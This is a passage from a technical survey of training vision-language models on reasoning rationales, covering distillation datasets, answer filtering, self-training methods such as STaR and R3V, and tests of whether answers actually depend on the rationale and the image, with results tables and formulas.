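Most of the other changes in HoneyBee lowered accuracy. Removing the questions that the teacher could answer without the picture left 58% of the data, and students trained on it scored 36.5%. Students trained on half of the original data scored 37.6%, so having fewer examples doesn't fully explain the loss. The filter should have left better training material for visual reasoning, but the teacher may read pictures least reliably on the questions that require them. Keeping only the longer half of the rationales gave 36.4%, also below the result for half of the original data.

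### More images, questions or rationales

A developer can enlarge a dataset with new images, with more questions about each image, or with more rationales for each question. Bansal and colleagues tested all three on ViRL. They started with an eighth of the images, each with one question and one rationale, then multiplied one of these numbers at a time by two, four and eight. All three methods improved accuracy for both students. Going from half the data to the full set raised accuracy from 37.6% to 40.1%, which suggests the size of the effect.

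New images with reliable answers are scarce, so the final dataset grows mainly in the other two ways:

- For each of ViRL's 39,000 existing questions, the teacher wrote 16 rationales. About 400,000 of the 624,000 reached the known answer.
- For each image, the teacher also made up 14 new questions and wrote four rationales for each. Since these questions had no known answer, an answer that occurred at least three times out of four took its place. About 1 million rationales agreed with it.

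With captions and about a million text-only problems added, HoneyBee has 2.5 million examples but only 28,000 different images. Its rationales, including the captions, average about 600 words. They are mostly orderly solutions, and only about 32,000 contain the word "Wait", which is typical of exploratory traces.

| Student size | Original PLM | After HoneyBee | Best other model of similar size in the comparison |
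|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25.9% | 36.2% | 28.3% |
| 3 billion | 33.8% | 46.2% | 42.6% |
| 8 billion | 34.6% | 49.8% | 48.5% |

These are averages over ten benchmarks, five of which were not used to design the dataset. Accuracy kept rising as the number of examples grew from 250,000 to 2.5 million. Part of the gain over the original PLMs comes from learning to write out reasoning at all, so the comparison with other models is more informative. In that comparison, the advantage at 8 billion parameters is small.

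The 8-billion-parameter student came close to its teacher on MathVista (68.2% against 69.3%) but scored far lower on MMMU-Pro (33.8% against 51.2%). MMMU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and HoneyBee's mathematical rationales probably can't supply the knowledge of those subjects that a larger model has.

### What an answer filter lets through

A filter that compares final answers can't detect a bad rationale that happens to end in the right one. Suppose that a teacher reasons correctly on a share c of the questions and guesses among k options on the rest. The share of flawed rationales among those that pass is:

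flawed share = ((1 − c)/k) / (c + (1 − c)/k)

With four options and c = 0.8, the filter keeps the 80% of rationales that are sound and another 5% that reach the right answer by luck, so about 6% of the rationales it keeps are flawed. With c = 0.4, it keeps 40% that are sound and 15% that are lucky, and the flawed share rises to about 27%.

| Teacher reasons correctly on | Flawed before filtering | Flawed after, four options | Flawed after, two options |
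|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of questions | 20% | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| 40% of questions | 60% | 27.3% | 42.9% |

The filter therefore works worst on questions that are hard for the teacher, which is where developers need it most. Having few answer options makes the problem worse, and more than half of ScienceQA's questions have only two. Open-ended questions with numerical answers are safer because a random guess is rarely right.

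Not all real errors are random guesses. A teacher can misread a detail that doesn't affect the answer, or make two mistakes that cancel out. Cheng and colleagues found such flaws in many solutions with correct answers, so the percentages in the table are probably too optimistic for visual questions.

Sampling more rationales per question adds more hard questions to the training set but not necessarily more good reasoning. A teacher that guesses among four options has a 99% chance of choosing the right one at least once in 16 attempts, and the question then enters the training set with only flawed rationales. Developers can limit this by dropping questions that the teacher seldom answers correctly. The 25% minimum that Zhang and colleagues used for their preference pairs would be too low for four-option questions, because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy on average.

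HoneyBee's substitute for a known answer fails in a different way, when the teacher misreads the picture the same way every time. The wrong answer then wins the vote, and the filter keeps the rationales that support it. The rule does remove most guesses, because at least three of four independent guesses among four options would match only about 20% of the time.

In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, filtering helped for only two of the six sources, ViRL and ThinkLite-VL-Hard. Students trained on the other four did slightly better without it. But the filter removed between 39% and 64% of each dataset, so these results don't show that wrong rationales are as good as right ones. Halving the ViRL data hurt performance so much that if students do nearly as well on a filtered set as on the full one, the filtered set probably contains better examples on average. Comparing each filtered set with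 a random sample of the same size would show whether it does.

Some discarded rationales are also worth keeping. A rationale may describe the picture correctly and make an arithmetic error only in the last line, so most of its text would still be good training material. Others reach the correct answer but are discarded because the dataset's answer is wrong.

### Showing the teacher the answer

A teacher model that is given the correct answer can write a rationale for every question, including those it would otherwise get wrong. Having the answer can improve the reasoning, for example by leading the teacher to recheck a label it had misread, but it can also lead the teacher to fabricate evidence for the answer.

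Showing the teacher the answer makes the filter much weaker, because every rationale passes if the teacher always ends with the answer it received. The share of flawed rationales then stays at 20% or 60% in the two cases above, unless seeing the answer also improves the reasoning. The teacher may also commit to the answer before deriving it, which greatly reduced what students learned in text-only mathematics. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to begin with the answer, which addresses the wording, but it could still choose visual clues to fit the answer.

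GPT-4o did not always follow the answer it received. One A-OKVQA photograph shows a sign for a dentist, Dr. Eng, but the annotation lists the heart as the body part the doctor works on. GPT-4o read the sign and answered "teeth". For a chart of film earnings, it correctly added 157.9 and 146.06 to get 303.96, but the annotation had 204.41. Zhang and colleagues examined such disagreements and found errors in the annotations. The filter still removed these examples, discarding correct rationales because they contradicted wrong answers.

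Those cases show that a strong teacher can reject a wrong hint when the picture plainly contradicts it. They do not show how often GPT-4o accepted a wrong hint, because the filter keeps rationales that agree with the annotation even when the annotation is wrong. To estimate that, people would have to compare a random sample of the kept rationales with the pictures.

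## Rationales written by the model being trained

In *self-training* on rationales, the model writes rationales for the training questions, usually in a large batch before fine-tuning begins. A rule selects some of them, usually those that end in the known answer, and developers fine-tune the model on the selected text with the ordinary SFT loss. Distillation uses the same loss on text from another model. RL also uses the model's own samples, but it draws new ones throughout training, and most versions make low-scoring outputs less likely, while self-training usually just discards them.

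### The STaR loop

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced the best-known version for text-only models. The name stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. Each round has these steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples (ten for commonsense questions) and have it write a rationale and an answer for every training question.
2. Keep the rationales that end in the right answer.
3. For each failed question, put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and ask for a new rationale. Keep it if it ends in that answer, but delete the hint from the stored example.
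4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model, not the latest version, on everything kept.
5. Use the result to write the next round's rationales, and stop when accuracy levels off.

Step 2 resembles RL with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. If the model writes rationale R and answer Â for input X, and the right answer is A, the gradient of the expected reward is:

∇J = E[1(Â = A) · ∇ log p(R, Â | X)]

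The factor 1(Â = A) is zero for a wrong answer, so only samples with correct answers change the weights, as in SFT on a filtered set. STaR approximates this gradient by taking the model's most likely output instead of a random sample, and by training many times on the same batch. Step 3 departs further from this gradient because the model is given the answer before it writes the rationale.

Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters:

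| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with worked examples | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without the hint | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with the hint | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The hint helped on CommonsenseQA, where it added 8.5% of the training questions to the final set. On GSM8K it added only 0.5%, so it is unlikely to have made much difference there.

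### The case for self-written rationales, and the objections

One argument for self-training is that the model already assigns fairly high probability to its own rationales. Much of the loss from imitating someone else's rationale comes from unfamiliar wording, so training on its own can concentrate on which line of reasoning the model follows. Its own rationales also resemble the text it will have to continue when it answers, which should reduce compounding errors.

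But a model's rationales can also repeat its misreadings. If it can't tell the letters on two magnets apart, it won't write reliable rationales about their poles. The model also needs some initial ability. Zelikman and colleagues could not start the loop with the smaller GPT-2, even on arithmetic.

Self-training also saves people from writing a rationale for each question, though they still have to supply the answers and usually a few rationales to start from. Filtering by answer keeps rationales that reach the right answer by luck, as it does when a stronger model writes them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Diving into Self-Evolving Training for Multimodal Reasoning*, found large differences in quality among solutions with right answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter VLM on its own solutions to mathematical questions about images. Keeping two random correct solutions per question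 gave 55.5% on MathVista, while keeping the two that a step-scoring model rated highest gave 59.2%. The highest-rated solutions were shorter and more relevant to the question.

The most ambitious claim is that repeated rounds keep improving the model, since a model trained on better rationales then writes better ones. STaR's arithmetic results support this. Without the hint, GPT-J generally learned to add numbers of a given length only after it had learned to add numbers one digit shorter.

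A question the model never solves adds nothing to the training set, no matter how many samples are drawn. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, 16 samples give it a 56% chance of being included. Sampling more randomly is not a good substitute for the hint. Zelikman and colleagues found that it produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse than those trained without hints.

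The hint allows these questions to be added to the training data, but it can also lead the model to give an answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning. In one variant, GPT-J saw some hints during training. When it was asked where a man was waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people wait for flights at airports, then chose the hinted answer, "train station".

Repeated rounds also narrow the range of solutions the model generates. Liu and colleagues found that the accuracy of the model's most likely answer rose during training, while the share of questions it could solve at least once in several attempts fell. This leaves fewer new solutions to train on in later rounds. Adjusting the randomness of sampling during training slowed the decline. They also got better results when they continued from the latest model than when they used a method that restarts from the original,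 as STaR does (57.2% against 55.1% on MathVista).

*HY-Embodied-0.5* (2026), which describes models for robots and other physical agents, alternates self-training with RL. It drops questions that the model already solves reliably or cannot solve, and a stronger model scores the remaining rationales. Self-training has become one stage among several, sometimes with an outside teacher.

### R3V and learning from wrong solutions

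STaR discards wrong solutions. Cheng and colleagues use them in R3V, a method for VLMs released in November 2024. The model writes three solutions per question in each round, and the answer decides whether a solution counts as positive or negative. These solutions provide three kinds of training example:

- **Solve:** given the image and question, write a positive solution.
- **Refine:** given the image, question and a negative solution, write a positive one.
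- **Select:** given the image, question and three candidate solutions, at least one of them positive, write the right answer.

If y⁺ is a positive solution, y⁻ a negative one and C the three candidates, the loss is:

L = −Σ log p(y⁺ | X) − Σ log p(y⁺ | y⁻, X) − Σ log p(A | C, X)

All three terms are ordinary SFT losses.

In the main experiments, R3V did not start from the model's own rationales alone. GPT-4o first wrote between 536 and 1,000 for each dataset, and training on these gave the starting model. The results for Qwen-VL were:

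| Training | TabMWP (tables) | ChartQA | CLEVR-Math | GeoQA (geometry) | M3CoT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 66.00% | 46.64% | 65.20% | 33.03% | 48.96% | 51.97% |
| GPT-4o rationales | 62.30% | 46.72% | 51.83% | 31.43% | 47.41% | 47.94% |
| STaR | 77.84% | 53.60% | 61.45% | 34.08% | 50.47% | 55.49% |
| R3V | 83.27% | 57.36% | 68.81% | 39.25% | 54.66% | 60.67% |

The paper reports an average of 64.37% for R3V, 12.4 points above answer-only training, but R3V's average includes its 82.89% on MiniWob, a web-navigation test for which answer-only training has no score. On the five datasets where both have scores, R3V leads by 8.7 points, or by 5.8 with LLaVA-1.5. The comparison with GPT-4o's rationales is weak evidence about distillation, because the model trained on them saw at most 1,000 per dataset, while self-training drew on as many as 23,059 questions.

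Sampling solutions over several rounds worked better than sampling them all at once. Qwen-VL averaged 64.37% across six datasets with the full method, compared with 60.64% when 12 solutions per question were sampled in a single round. Qwen2-VL, a later model, could also start without help from GPT-4o. Training only on its own rationales raised its GeoQA score from 17.11 to 51.72.

Adding plain preference training with DPO to STaR barely helped, raising LLaVA-1.5's average from 55.81% to 55.90%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the many correct answers that came with flawed rationales, because DPO rewards the whole text of such a solution, including any misread label. The ablations fit this explanation. Removing the selection task, whose target is only the answer, lowered the score by 3.6 points, while removing the refinement task, whose target is a full and possibly flawed rationale,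 lowered it by 1.9.

### Describing the image before reasoning

Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna (2025), in *See, Think, Learn*, try to improve the rationales themselves. Their model must write a caption, then its reasoning, then a conclusion. They keep only solutions that reach the right answer without a hint.

For each question it solved, the model also explains why every other option is wrong. It sees the right answer while writing these *negative rationales*, but not when it trains on them. For the magnets, one might be "Repel is wrong because the nearest poles are north and south." These are meant to be correct explanations, unlike R3V's negative solutions.

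The method, STL for short, was tested on parts of M3CoT with LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first two rows show the models before training.

| Method | LLaVA, commonsense | LLaVA, natural science | LLaVA, language science | LLaVA, social science | Qwen, commonsense | Qwen, language science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 57.58% | 36.40% | 45.02% | 29.62% | 82.20% | 72.51% |
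| Prompted to reason | 54.94% | 35.50% | 35.54% | 24.68% | 80.00% | 57.34% |
| Trained on answers only | 60.22% | 46.10% | 46.92% | 34.24% | 82.42% | 79.15% |
| STaR | 64.98% | 53.90% | 48.82% | 41.88% | 81.54% | 80.57% |
| R3V | 62.64% | – | 45.97% | – | 80.44% | 74.88% |
| STL | 67.19% | 50.45% | 55.92% | 43.79% | 84.32% | 86.41% |
| Trained on M3CoT's rationales | 60.44% | – | 66.82% | – | 78.68% | 72.98% |

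STL beat answer-only training in all six columns, by between 1.9 and 9.6 points. With LLaVA, its average lead over STaR is 1.9 points rather than the reported 3.1, because STaR's four scores average 52.40% and the paper prints 51.21%. According to the supplement to *See, Think, Learn* (2026), STaR ran without worked examples in the prompt and R3V without its GPT-4o start, both of which were part of the original methods.

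STaR got the highest score on natural science. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that the hint encourages. In their example, the model must choose which of two animals is camouflaged in a sandy desert. The hint marks the picture of the lizard as correct, and the model writes that the polar bear is adapted to the desert, then chooses the lizard. The rationale is bad, but that doesn't explain a higher score on test questions, which have no hint. The benefit of training on more of the difficult questions may have outweighed the harm from such examples.

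In ablations on LLaVA, self-training on correct solutions without captions or negative rationales gave 59.56% on commonsense and 46.44% on language science, slightly below answer-only training. Adding captions raised these scores to 64.62% and 48.34%, and adding negative rationales raised them to 67.19% and 55.92%. A question with four options yields three negative rationales, so some of the gain from negative rationales may come from having more training text.

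As with LLaVA-CoT, the format alone does little to ensure that the reasoning adds information. In one published example, the task is to give the scientific name of a flower. The caption already includes the species name, and the reasoning only repeats it.

### Checking the caption as well as the answer

In June 2026, the same researchers addressed this weakness in *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna, 2026), which keeps a rationale only if its caption also passes an automatic check. One program measures how well the caption matches the image, and another reads any text in the image and compares it with the caption. When text covers more of the image, the text check is stricter and the image check is looser.

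If the caption passes but the answer is wrong, the model tries again with its own caption in the prompt. This gives failed questions another chance without revealing the answer. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

| Training data | Language science | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 49.76% | 62.42% |
| Right answer and approved caption | 60.66% | 69.45% |
| The same, with second attempts from the start | 57.34% | 65.05% |
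| The same, with second attempts added later | 64.93% | 72.74% |

The caption check alone added 10.9 and 7.0 points, which is strong evidence that bad descriptions had been limiting self-training. Cleaner questions don't explain the full method's gain, since training on only the answers to the questions the method kept gave just 45.34% on language science. DPO again did poorly, at 50.71%. The caption check relies on outside models and probably misses some decisive details. For example, two captions of the magnets that differ only in "north" and "south" would likely get similar scores.

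The gains were much smaller with a stronger model, Qwen2-VL. The method beat answer-only training by 12 to 18 points across the four subjects with LLaVA, but by only 2 to 4 with Qwen2-VL. With Qwen2-VL, R3V never beat answer-only training, and STaR beat it only in natural and social science.

Checking the answer can fail to filter out bad rationales if the answers are predictable. Sharma and colleagues found that LLaVA tends to choose option A. When most correct answers in a subject were also A, the model could pass the filter by always choosing A, whatever its rationale, and self-training could collapse. They prevented this by selecting data with the same mix of answer letters as the full training set.

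### Do they match human rationales?

On commonsense questions, training on self-written rationales worked better than training on M3CoT's. LLaVA scored 6.8 points higher with STL than with M3CoT's rationales, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 5.6 points higher. Without negative rationales, LLaVA still scored 4.2 points higher.

Self-written rationales fell short in language science. LLaVA scored 66.82% with M3CoT's rationales and 55.92% with STL, a difference of about 23 questions if the test has 211, as most of the scores imply. With positive self-written rationales alone, the gap was 18.5 points. These questions mostly use images full of text, which LLaVA-1.5 often misreads, so a human rationale can supply words the model would have missed. The 2026 method, which checks captions against that text, nearly closed the gap at 64.93%, though with somewhat different training settings.

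Qwen2.5-VL scored 86.41% on language science after training on its own rationales and 72.98% after training on M3CoT's. The gap doesn't show that the model writes better explanations than people do, because M3CoT's rationales are partly machine-written and were a weak standard for this model. Training on them gave lower scores on both subjects than training on answers alone.

Direct judgments of quality have a similar problem. Crowd workers were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's rationales to human ones for CommonsenseQA, but the human collection included entries such as "The only answer that makes sense". Zelikman and colleagues reject the conclusion that their model had reached human level. The workers also saw only questions that the model had answered correctly, so they did not judge the rationales most likely to be wrong.

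## Whether the answer depends on the rationale and on the image

Checking captions can keep false descriptions out of a training set, but a model that learns to describe images correctly may still answer without using its descriptions. A rationale can have three separate properties. It is *plausible* if a person finds it convincing, *grounded* if its statements about the image are true, and *faithful* if it determines the answer.

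In the magnet example, the rationale "The nearest poles are both south, so the magnets repel" is plausible but not grounded. It is also faithful if it leads the model to answer (B). The text-only version of Multimodal-CoT seems to have made many errors of this kind. In MC-CoT's chart example, however, the wrong temperature unit did not determine the model's choice.

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four VLMs on machine-written rationales about whether an image is persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home". The average groundedness score rose from 61.5 to 79.3, but the score for how sensitive the models' decisions were to changes in the visual evidence cited in their rationales fell from 75.1 to 65.7. Accuracy was about the same as after training on answers alone.

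### Two routes from the image to the answer

When a model writes its rationale first, information from the image can reach the answer in two ways:

| Route | In the magnet example |
|---|---|
| Image → rationale → answer | The model writes that a north pole faces a south pole, then reads those words and answers (A). |
| Image → answer | The model reads the poles from the image again as it answers, whatever it has written. |

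A model may also use neither route and choose (A) because questions with this wording often have that answer.

The SFT loss does not require the model to use the rationale to reach its answer. The answer part of the loss is −log p(A | R, X), where X includes the image. In the training example, the gold rationale and the image both support (A). A model that gives (A) a probability of 0.98 therefore has an answer loss of about 0.02, no matter how it arrived at the answer.

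Only examples where the rationale and the image disagree could distinguish between answering from the rationale and answering from the image, and gold data contains few of them. A developer who added some would have to choose which answer to train on. Training on the answer that fits the image would teach the model to distrust rationales, while training on the answer that fits the false rationale would teach it to trust text over the image.

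Without such examples, a model probably learns to answer from whichever is easier to use, the rationale or the image. Multimodal-CoT's answering model seems to have relied on the rationale, even when it was false. A large VLM that can already answer directly has less to gain from reading its own rationale. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) observes that Multimodal-CoT improved how reasoning is generated but did not test whether the answer depends on it.

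### What each test can show

To find out which route a model uses, researchers change the rationale, the image or the moment at which the model must answer. Imagine three models that all write the correct rationale for the magnets but choose their answers differently:

| Test | Uses only the rationale | Uses only the image | Always picks (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the rationale with one that says both near poles are north | (B) | (A) | (A) |
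| Ask for the answer before any rationale | A guess | (A) | (A) |
| Blank the image but keep the true rationale | (A) | A guess | (A) |
| Turn one magnet around and let the model write a new rationale | (B) | (B) | (A) |

No single test distinguishes between a model that relies on its rationale, one that answers directly from the image, and one that always picks (A). Replacing the rationale changes the answer only if the model relies on it. Blanking the image while keeping the rationale doesn't change the answer of the model that relies on its rationale or the one that always picks (A), even though the rationale came from the image. Real models mix these strategies, so researchers usually measure changes in answer probabilities as well as in the chosen answer.

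An unchanged answer is hard to interpret. *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) removes one unit of a correct rationale at a time and counts how often the answer becomes wrong. If the deleted sentence is "Unlike poles attract", the next one may still state that the magnets in the question attract, so the answer can stay the same even though the model relies on the rationale. Making a model answer before it finishes its reasoning also gives ambiguous results, because the model may be able to answer an easy question correctly from the start and still change its answer if its reasoning goes wrong.

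*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) changes one visual fact by erasing an object from a photograph. The test uses 5,307 pairs of original and edited pictures. For each pair, it measures how far the probabilities of the answer options move:

shift = ½ · Σₖ |pₖ(original) − pₖ(edited)|

If removing an object from the image lowers the probability of one of two options from 0.9 to 0.3, the shift is 0.6. The score is the correlation between this shift and whether the model's explanation mentions the object, since a faithful explanation should mention the objects that matter most. In eight open VLMs, rationales written before the answer did not reliably mention those objects. Some left out an object whose removal had a large effect, and others mentioned one whose removal had little effect. Explanations written after the answer matched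 the effects better.

The explanation is written after the answer and can't have influenced it, so this test measures only whether the explanation reports the evidence behind the answer. The editing is also imperfect, with a correct edit and description in 87.9% of 141 manually checked examples.

### Rationale-Enhanced Decoding

*Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought* (Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa, 2025) replaced models' rationales with ones written for a different picture and question. The experiment used two sizes of Gemma 3 on GQA, a dataset of questions about objects and their relations in photographs. The models had no extra training on rationales for it.

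| What the model read besides the question | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 40.00% | 45.34% |
| Image and its own rationale | 41.08% | 41.76% |
| Image and an unrelated rationale | 41.88% | 41.75% |
| Its own rationale, no image | 40.15% | 37.87% |
| An unrelated rationale, no image | 7.40% | 16.21% |

When the image was present, the content of the rationale made almost no difference. Without the image, the models scored far higher with their own rationales than with unrelated ones, so the rationales did contain useful information. Results were similar when the rationale was a scene graph, a structured list of objects and relations. In the larger model, the image contributed much more to the output than the rationale when both were available.

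Rationale-Enhanced Decoding (RED) changes how the model chooses each word of its answer, without further training. The model makes one prediction from the image and question and another from the rationale and question, and RED multiplies them. If I is the image, Q the question, R the rationale and y the next token of the answer:

p_RED(y) ∝ p(y | I, Q) · p(y | R, Q)^λ

Both predictions also depend on the answer tokens already written. The exponent λ sets the influence of the rationale, and Yamaguchi and colleagues chose its value using validation data.

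Suppose the image alone gives (A) a probability of 0.6, a correct rationale alone gives it 0.9, and λ is 1. The products are 0.54 for (A) and 0.04 for (B), so (A) ends up with 93%. If a false rationale gives (A) only 0.1, the products are 0.06 and 0.36, and (A) falls to 14%.

Yamaguchi and colleagues prove that the rule is the best solution to a particular objective: maximize the expected log-probability of the answer given the rationale, with a penalty for moving away from the prediction based on the image. The proof does not show that this objective gives the most accurate answers. That depends on experiments like these on GQA, with scene graphs as rationales:

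| Model | Direct answer | Scene graph, normal decoding | RED, own scene graph | RED, GPT-4's | RED, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.00% | 44.54% | 45.87% | 48.93% | 39.36% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.34% | 44.50% | 47.50% | 50.04% | 43.29% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.88% | 46.69% | 61.92% | 63.11% | 41.74% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 65.22% | 60.43% | 65.91% | 67.88% | 58.70% |

Under RED, better rationales raise accuracy and unrelated ones lower it, so the answer now depends on their content. With a scene graph, Qwen2.5-VL gains 15.23 points over normal decoding, but only 1.04 over answering directly. The gain over direct answers is larger on MathVista, where text rationales with RED score 70.6%, compared with 64.7% for direct answers and 61.3% for normal reasoning.

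RED makes the answer depend on the rationale, but it doesn't ensure that the rationale is true. If the model misreads a pole, RED gives that mistake more influence on the answer. Neither of the two predictions uses the image and the rationale together, so the model can't check the rationale against the image.

### Early answers and unused images

Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens while a model writes its rationale, and how fine-tuning changes it, in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a smaller and a larger version of each of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 on the benchmarks ChartQA, CLEVR (questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects) and CV-Bench (a varied test of visual understanding).

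They interrupted each rationale after every token, added "Therefore the answer is", and measured the probability ℓₜ of the correct answer after t tokens. From this they calculated two scores:

early commitment = (1/T) · Σₜ [log ℓₜ(answer) − log ℓₜ(padding token)]

image dependence = (1/T) · Σₜ [log ℓₜ(with image) − log ℓₜ(with blank image)]

The padding token is a meaningless baseline. A high early-commitment score means that the model was already confident before it finished reasoning. Under the second formula, an image dependence of 0.69 means that the real image doubles the geometric mean probability of the correct answer.

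Before fine-tuning, the larger model of each family committed to an answer later than the smaller one on all three benchmarks. It also depended more on the image in eight of the nine comparisons and tied in the other. The smaller models often attended little to the image tokens until they reached the answer. In the smallest Qwen model on ChartQA, the few answer tokens gave the image 87.5% as much total attention as the entire rationale.

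Sinha and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on rationales that GPT-5 mini had written while given the correct answer. The table shows results averaged over the six models when they reason before answering, and it includes Attentive-CoT, Sinha and colleagues' own method.

| Benchmark and training | Accuracy | Early commitment | Image dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, no fine-tuning | 79.4% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
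| ChartQA, SFT | 85.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| ChartQA, Attentive-CoT | 86.9% | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| CLEVR, no fine-tuning | 79.3% | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| CLEVR, SFT | 79.8% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| CLEVR, Attentive-CoT | 83.6% | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| CV-Bench, no fine-tuning | 66.4% | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| CV-Bench, SFT | 73.2% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| CV-Bench, Attentive-CoT | 75.8% | 0.36 | 0.49 |

Ordinary SFT raised accuracy in 15 of the 18 model-benchmark combinations but reduced early commitment in only nine. Image dependence fell in 15. Sinha and colleagues conclude that SFT often makes models rely more on expectations learned from text.

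Image dependence may also have fallen because the models learned to take their answers from the rationale. The test blanks the image but keeps the gold rationale up to the point being tested, so such a model would no longer need the image once the rationale had described it. After SFT, the larger InternVL model scored −0.03 for image dependence on CLEVR, yet it answered 82.1% of the questions correctly. It is unlikely to have done that from the questions' wording alone, so it probably used the image to write its rationales. Replacing the gold rationale with a false one would show whether the model relied on the rationale or on general expectations.

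### Attentive-CoT

Attentive-CoT adds two terms to the SFT loss:

L = L_SFT + L_DC + L_VG

The first addition, L_DC, discourages early commitment. Let πₜ be the probability that the model gives the first answer token at position t of the rationale, and π_ans its probability where the answer actually begins. The term is the average over rationale positions of

log(1 + πₜ/π_ans)

This is 0.67 if πₜ is 0.90 and π_ans is 0.95, and about 0.01 if πₜ is 0.01. To save computation, Sinha and colleagues apply it only to the first half of the rationale.

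This penalty differs from the early-commitment test, in which the model is prompted for its answer outright. The penalty uses πₜ, the probability that the answer comes next in the middle of the reasoning. A model's internal state could already determine its answer, and the model could still avoid the penalty by predicting the next word of the rationale. But the early-commitment scores fell, so the training affected more than the next-word probability it penalized.

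L_VG falls as the model attends more to the image while writing. It is the average of −log aₜ, where aₜ is the share of attention at position t that goes to the image tokens, averaged over all layers and attention heads. For example, −log aₜ is 2.30 when the share is 10% and 0.92 when it is 40%.

Attentive-CoT was more accurate than ordinary SFT in 17 of the 18 combinations, all except the larger InternVL model on ChartQA. On two related benchmarks that the models had not trained on, EvoCharts and Super-CLEVR, it improved all 12 results, by an average of 2.5 and 2.3 points respectively. Models trained only on answers, which write no rationale, were still more accurate than Attentive-CoT in all six cases on ChartQA, but in only one on CLEVR.

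Attention is an imperfect measure of how much the model uses the image. A token can receive a large weight but contribute little, because its effect also depends on the vector that the weight multiplies. Information from the image may also reach the answer through text tokens that received it in earlier layers. And L_VG rewards attention to any part of the picture, so attention to the table under the magnets counts as much as attention to their poles. Sinha and colleagues accept that attention alone does not establish faithfulness, and they treat the higher attention after training only as a check that the loss had its intended effect.

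The better evidence comes from covering the part of the image needed for the answer in 500 examples that all the compared methods had answered correctly with the full image. This lowered confidence in the correct answer by 59.9 points on CLEVR and 44.2 on ChartQA after Attentive-CoT training, compared with 28.1 and 15.6 after ordinary SFT. This is good evidence that Attentive-CoT makes the model's answers depend more on the relevant region than SFT does.

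Attentive-CoT compares less favorably with the models before fine-tuning. In the blank-image test, it depended more on the image than the original model in seven cases, less in nine, and equally in two. When Sinha and colleagues blurred the images, the original models depended on them more than Attentive-CoT did in all six cases reported. Attentive-CoT seems to recover part of the image dependence that SFT removed, but not to reliably raise it above the original level.

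### Rationales that point to image regions

Another remedy is to include the location of the evidence in the rationale. For the magnets, the rationale could contain the coordinates of a box around the two facing ends, followed by the names of the poles. A person or a program can check a box against the picture more easily than they can check a sentence.

*VisReason* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on Visual CoT (2024), using its images, its questions and its single box for each question. GPT-4.1 nano briefly describes the scene, proposes a box and gives a reason for looking there. Software then adjusts the box so that it contains the known target. The process repeats on this smaller region until the box is at most twice the target's area, or for at most three rounds. The dataset has 489,000 examples. For 165,000 of these, a stronger model writes the text and also receives estimates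 of which objects are nearer to the camera.

The training target is a sequence of reasoning text and box coordinates, and the loss is ordinary SFT. When the trained model writes a box, the system crops the image to that region, encodes the crop and adds it to the input for the next step. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way and had GPT-4o mini rate its answers from 0 to 1 on 11 test sets:

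| Model and answer format | Text and documents | Bird species | General questions | Spatial relations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, direct | 0.920 | 0.681 | 0.739 | 0.598 | 0.770 |
| Trained model, with boxes and crops | 0.892 | 0.831 | 0.745 | 0.722 | 0.802 |
| Trained model, direct | 0.916 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.599 | 0.769 |

The trained model improved only when it wrote out its steps and received the crops, so its answers depend on something in that process. The experiment does not separate the effect of the crops from that of the written steps.

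The gain is also narrow. When the average is weighted by the number of questions, the whole improvement comes from one test set, Open Images, where the score rose from 0.498 to 0.805. The models listed as trained on this family of data score about 0.8 on Open Images, while the others score between 0.50 and 0.62, so part of the gain may come from learning how the answers in that test set are worded. The improvement on bird species is better evidence for cropping, because small markings can distinguish two species.

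*VG-CoT* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) links several image regions to each rationale. An object detector and a text reader first mark boxes in the image. GPT-4o then receives the image, question, answer and boxes, and writes a rationale that cites the boxes. Finally, another detector searches for the objects mentioned in the rationale and adds their boxes. The resulting 13,826 examples have about four boxes each.

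Lim and colleagues fine-tuned four VLMs to write the grounded reasoning and then the answer. Accuracy rose from 48.7% to 62.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 68.5% to 73.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The other two models gained 5.0 and 7.4 points. They did not train the models on the same answers without the rationales or boxes for comparison, so some of the gain may come from training on similar questions.

### Does a correct box show that the model used the region?

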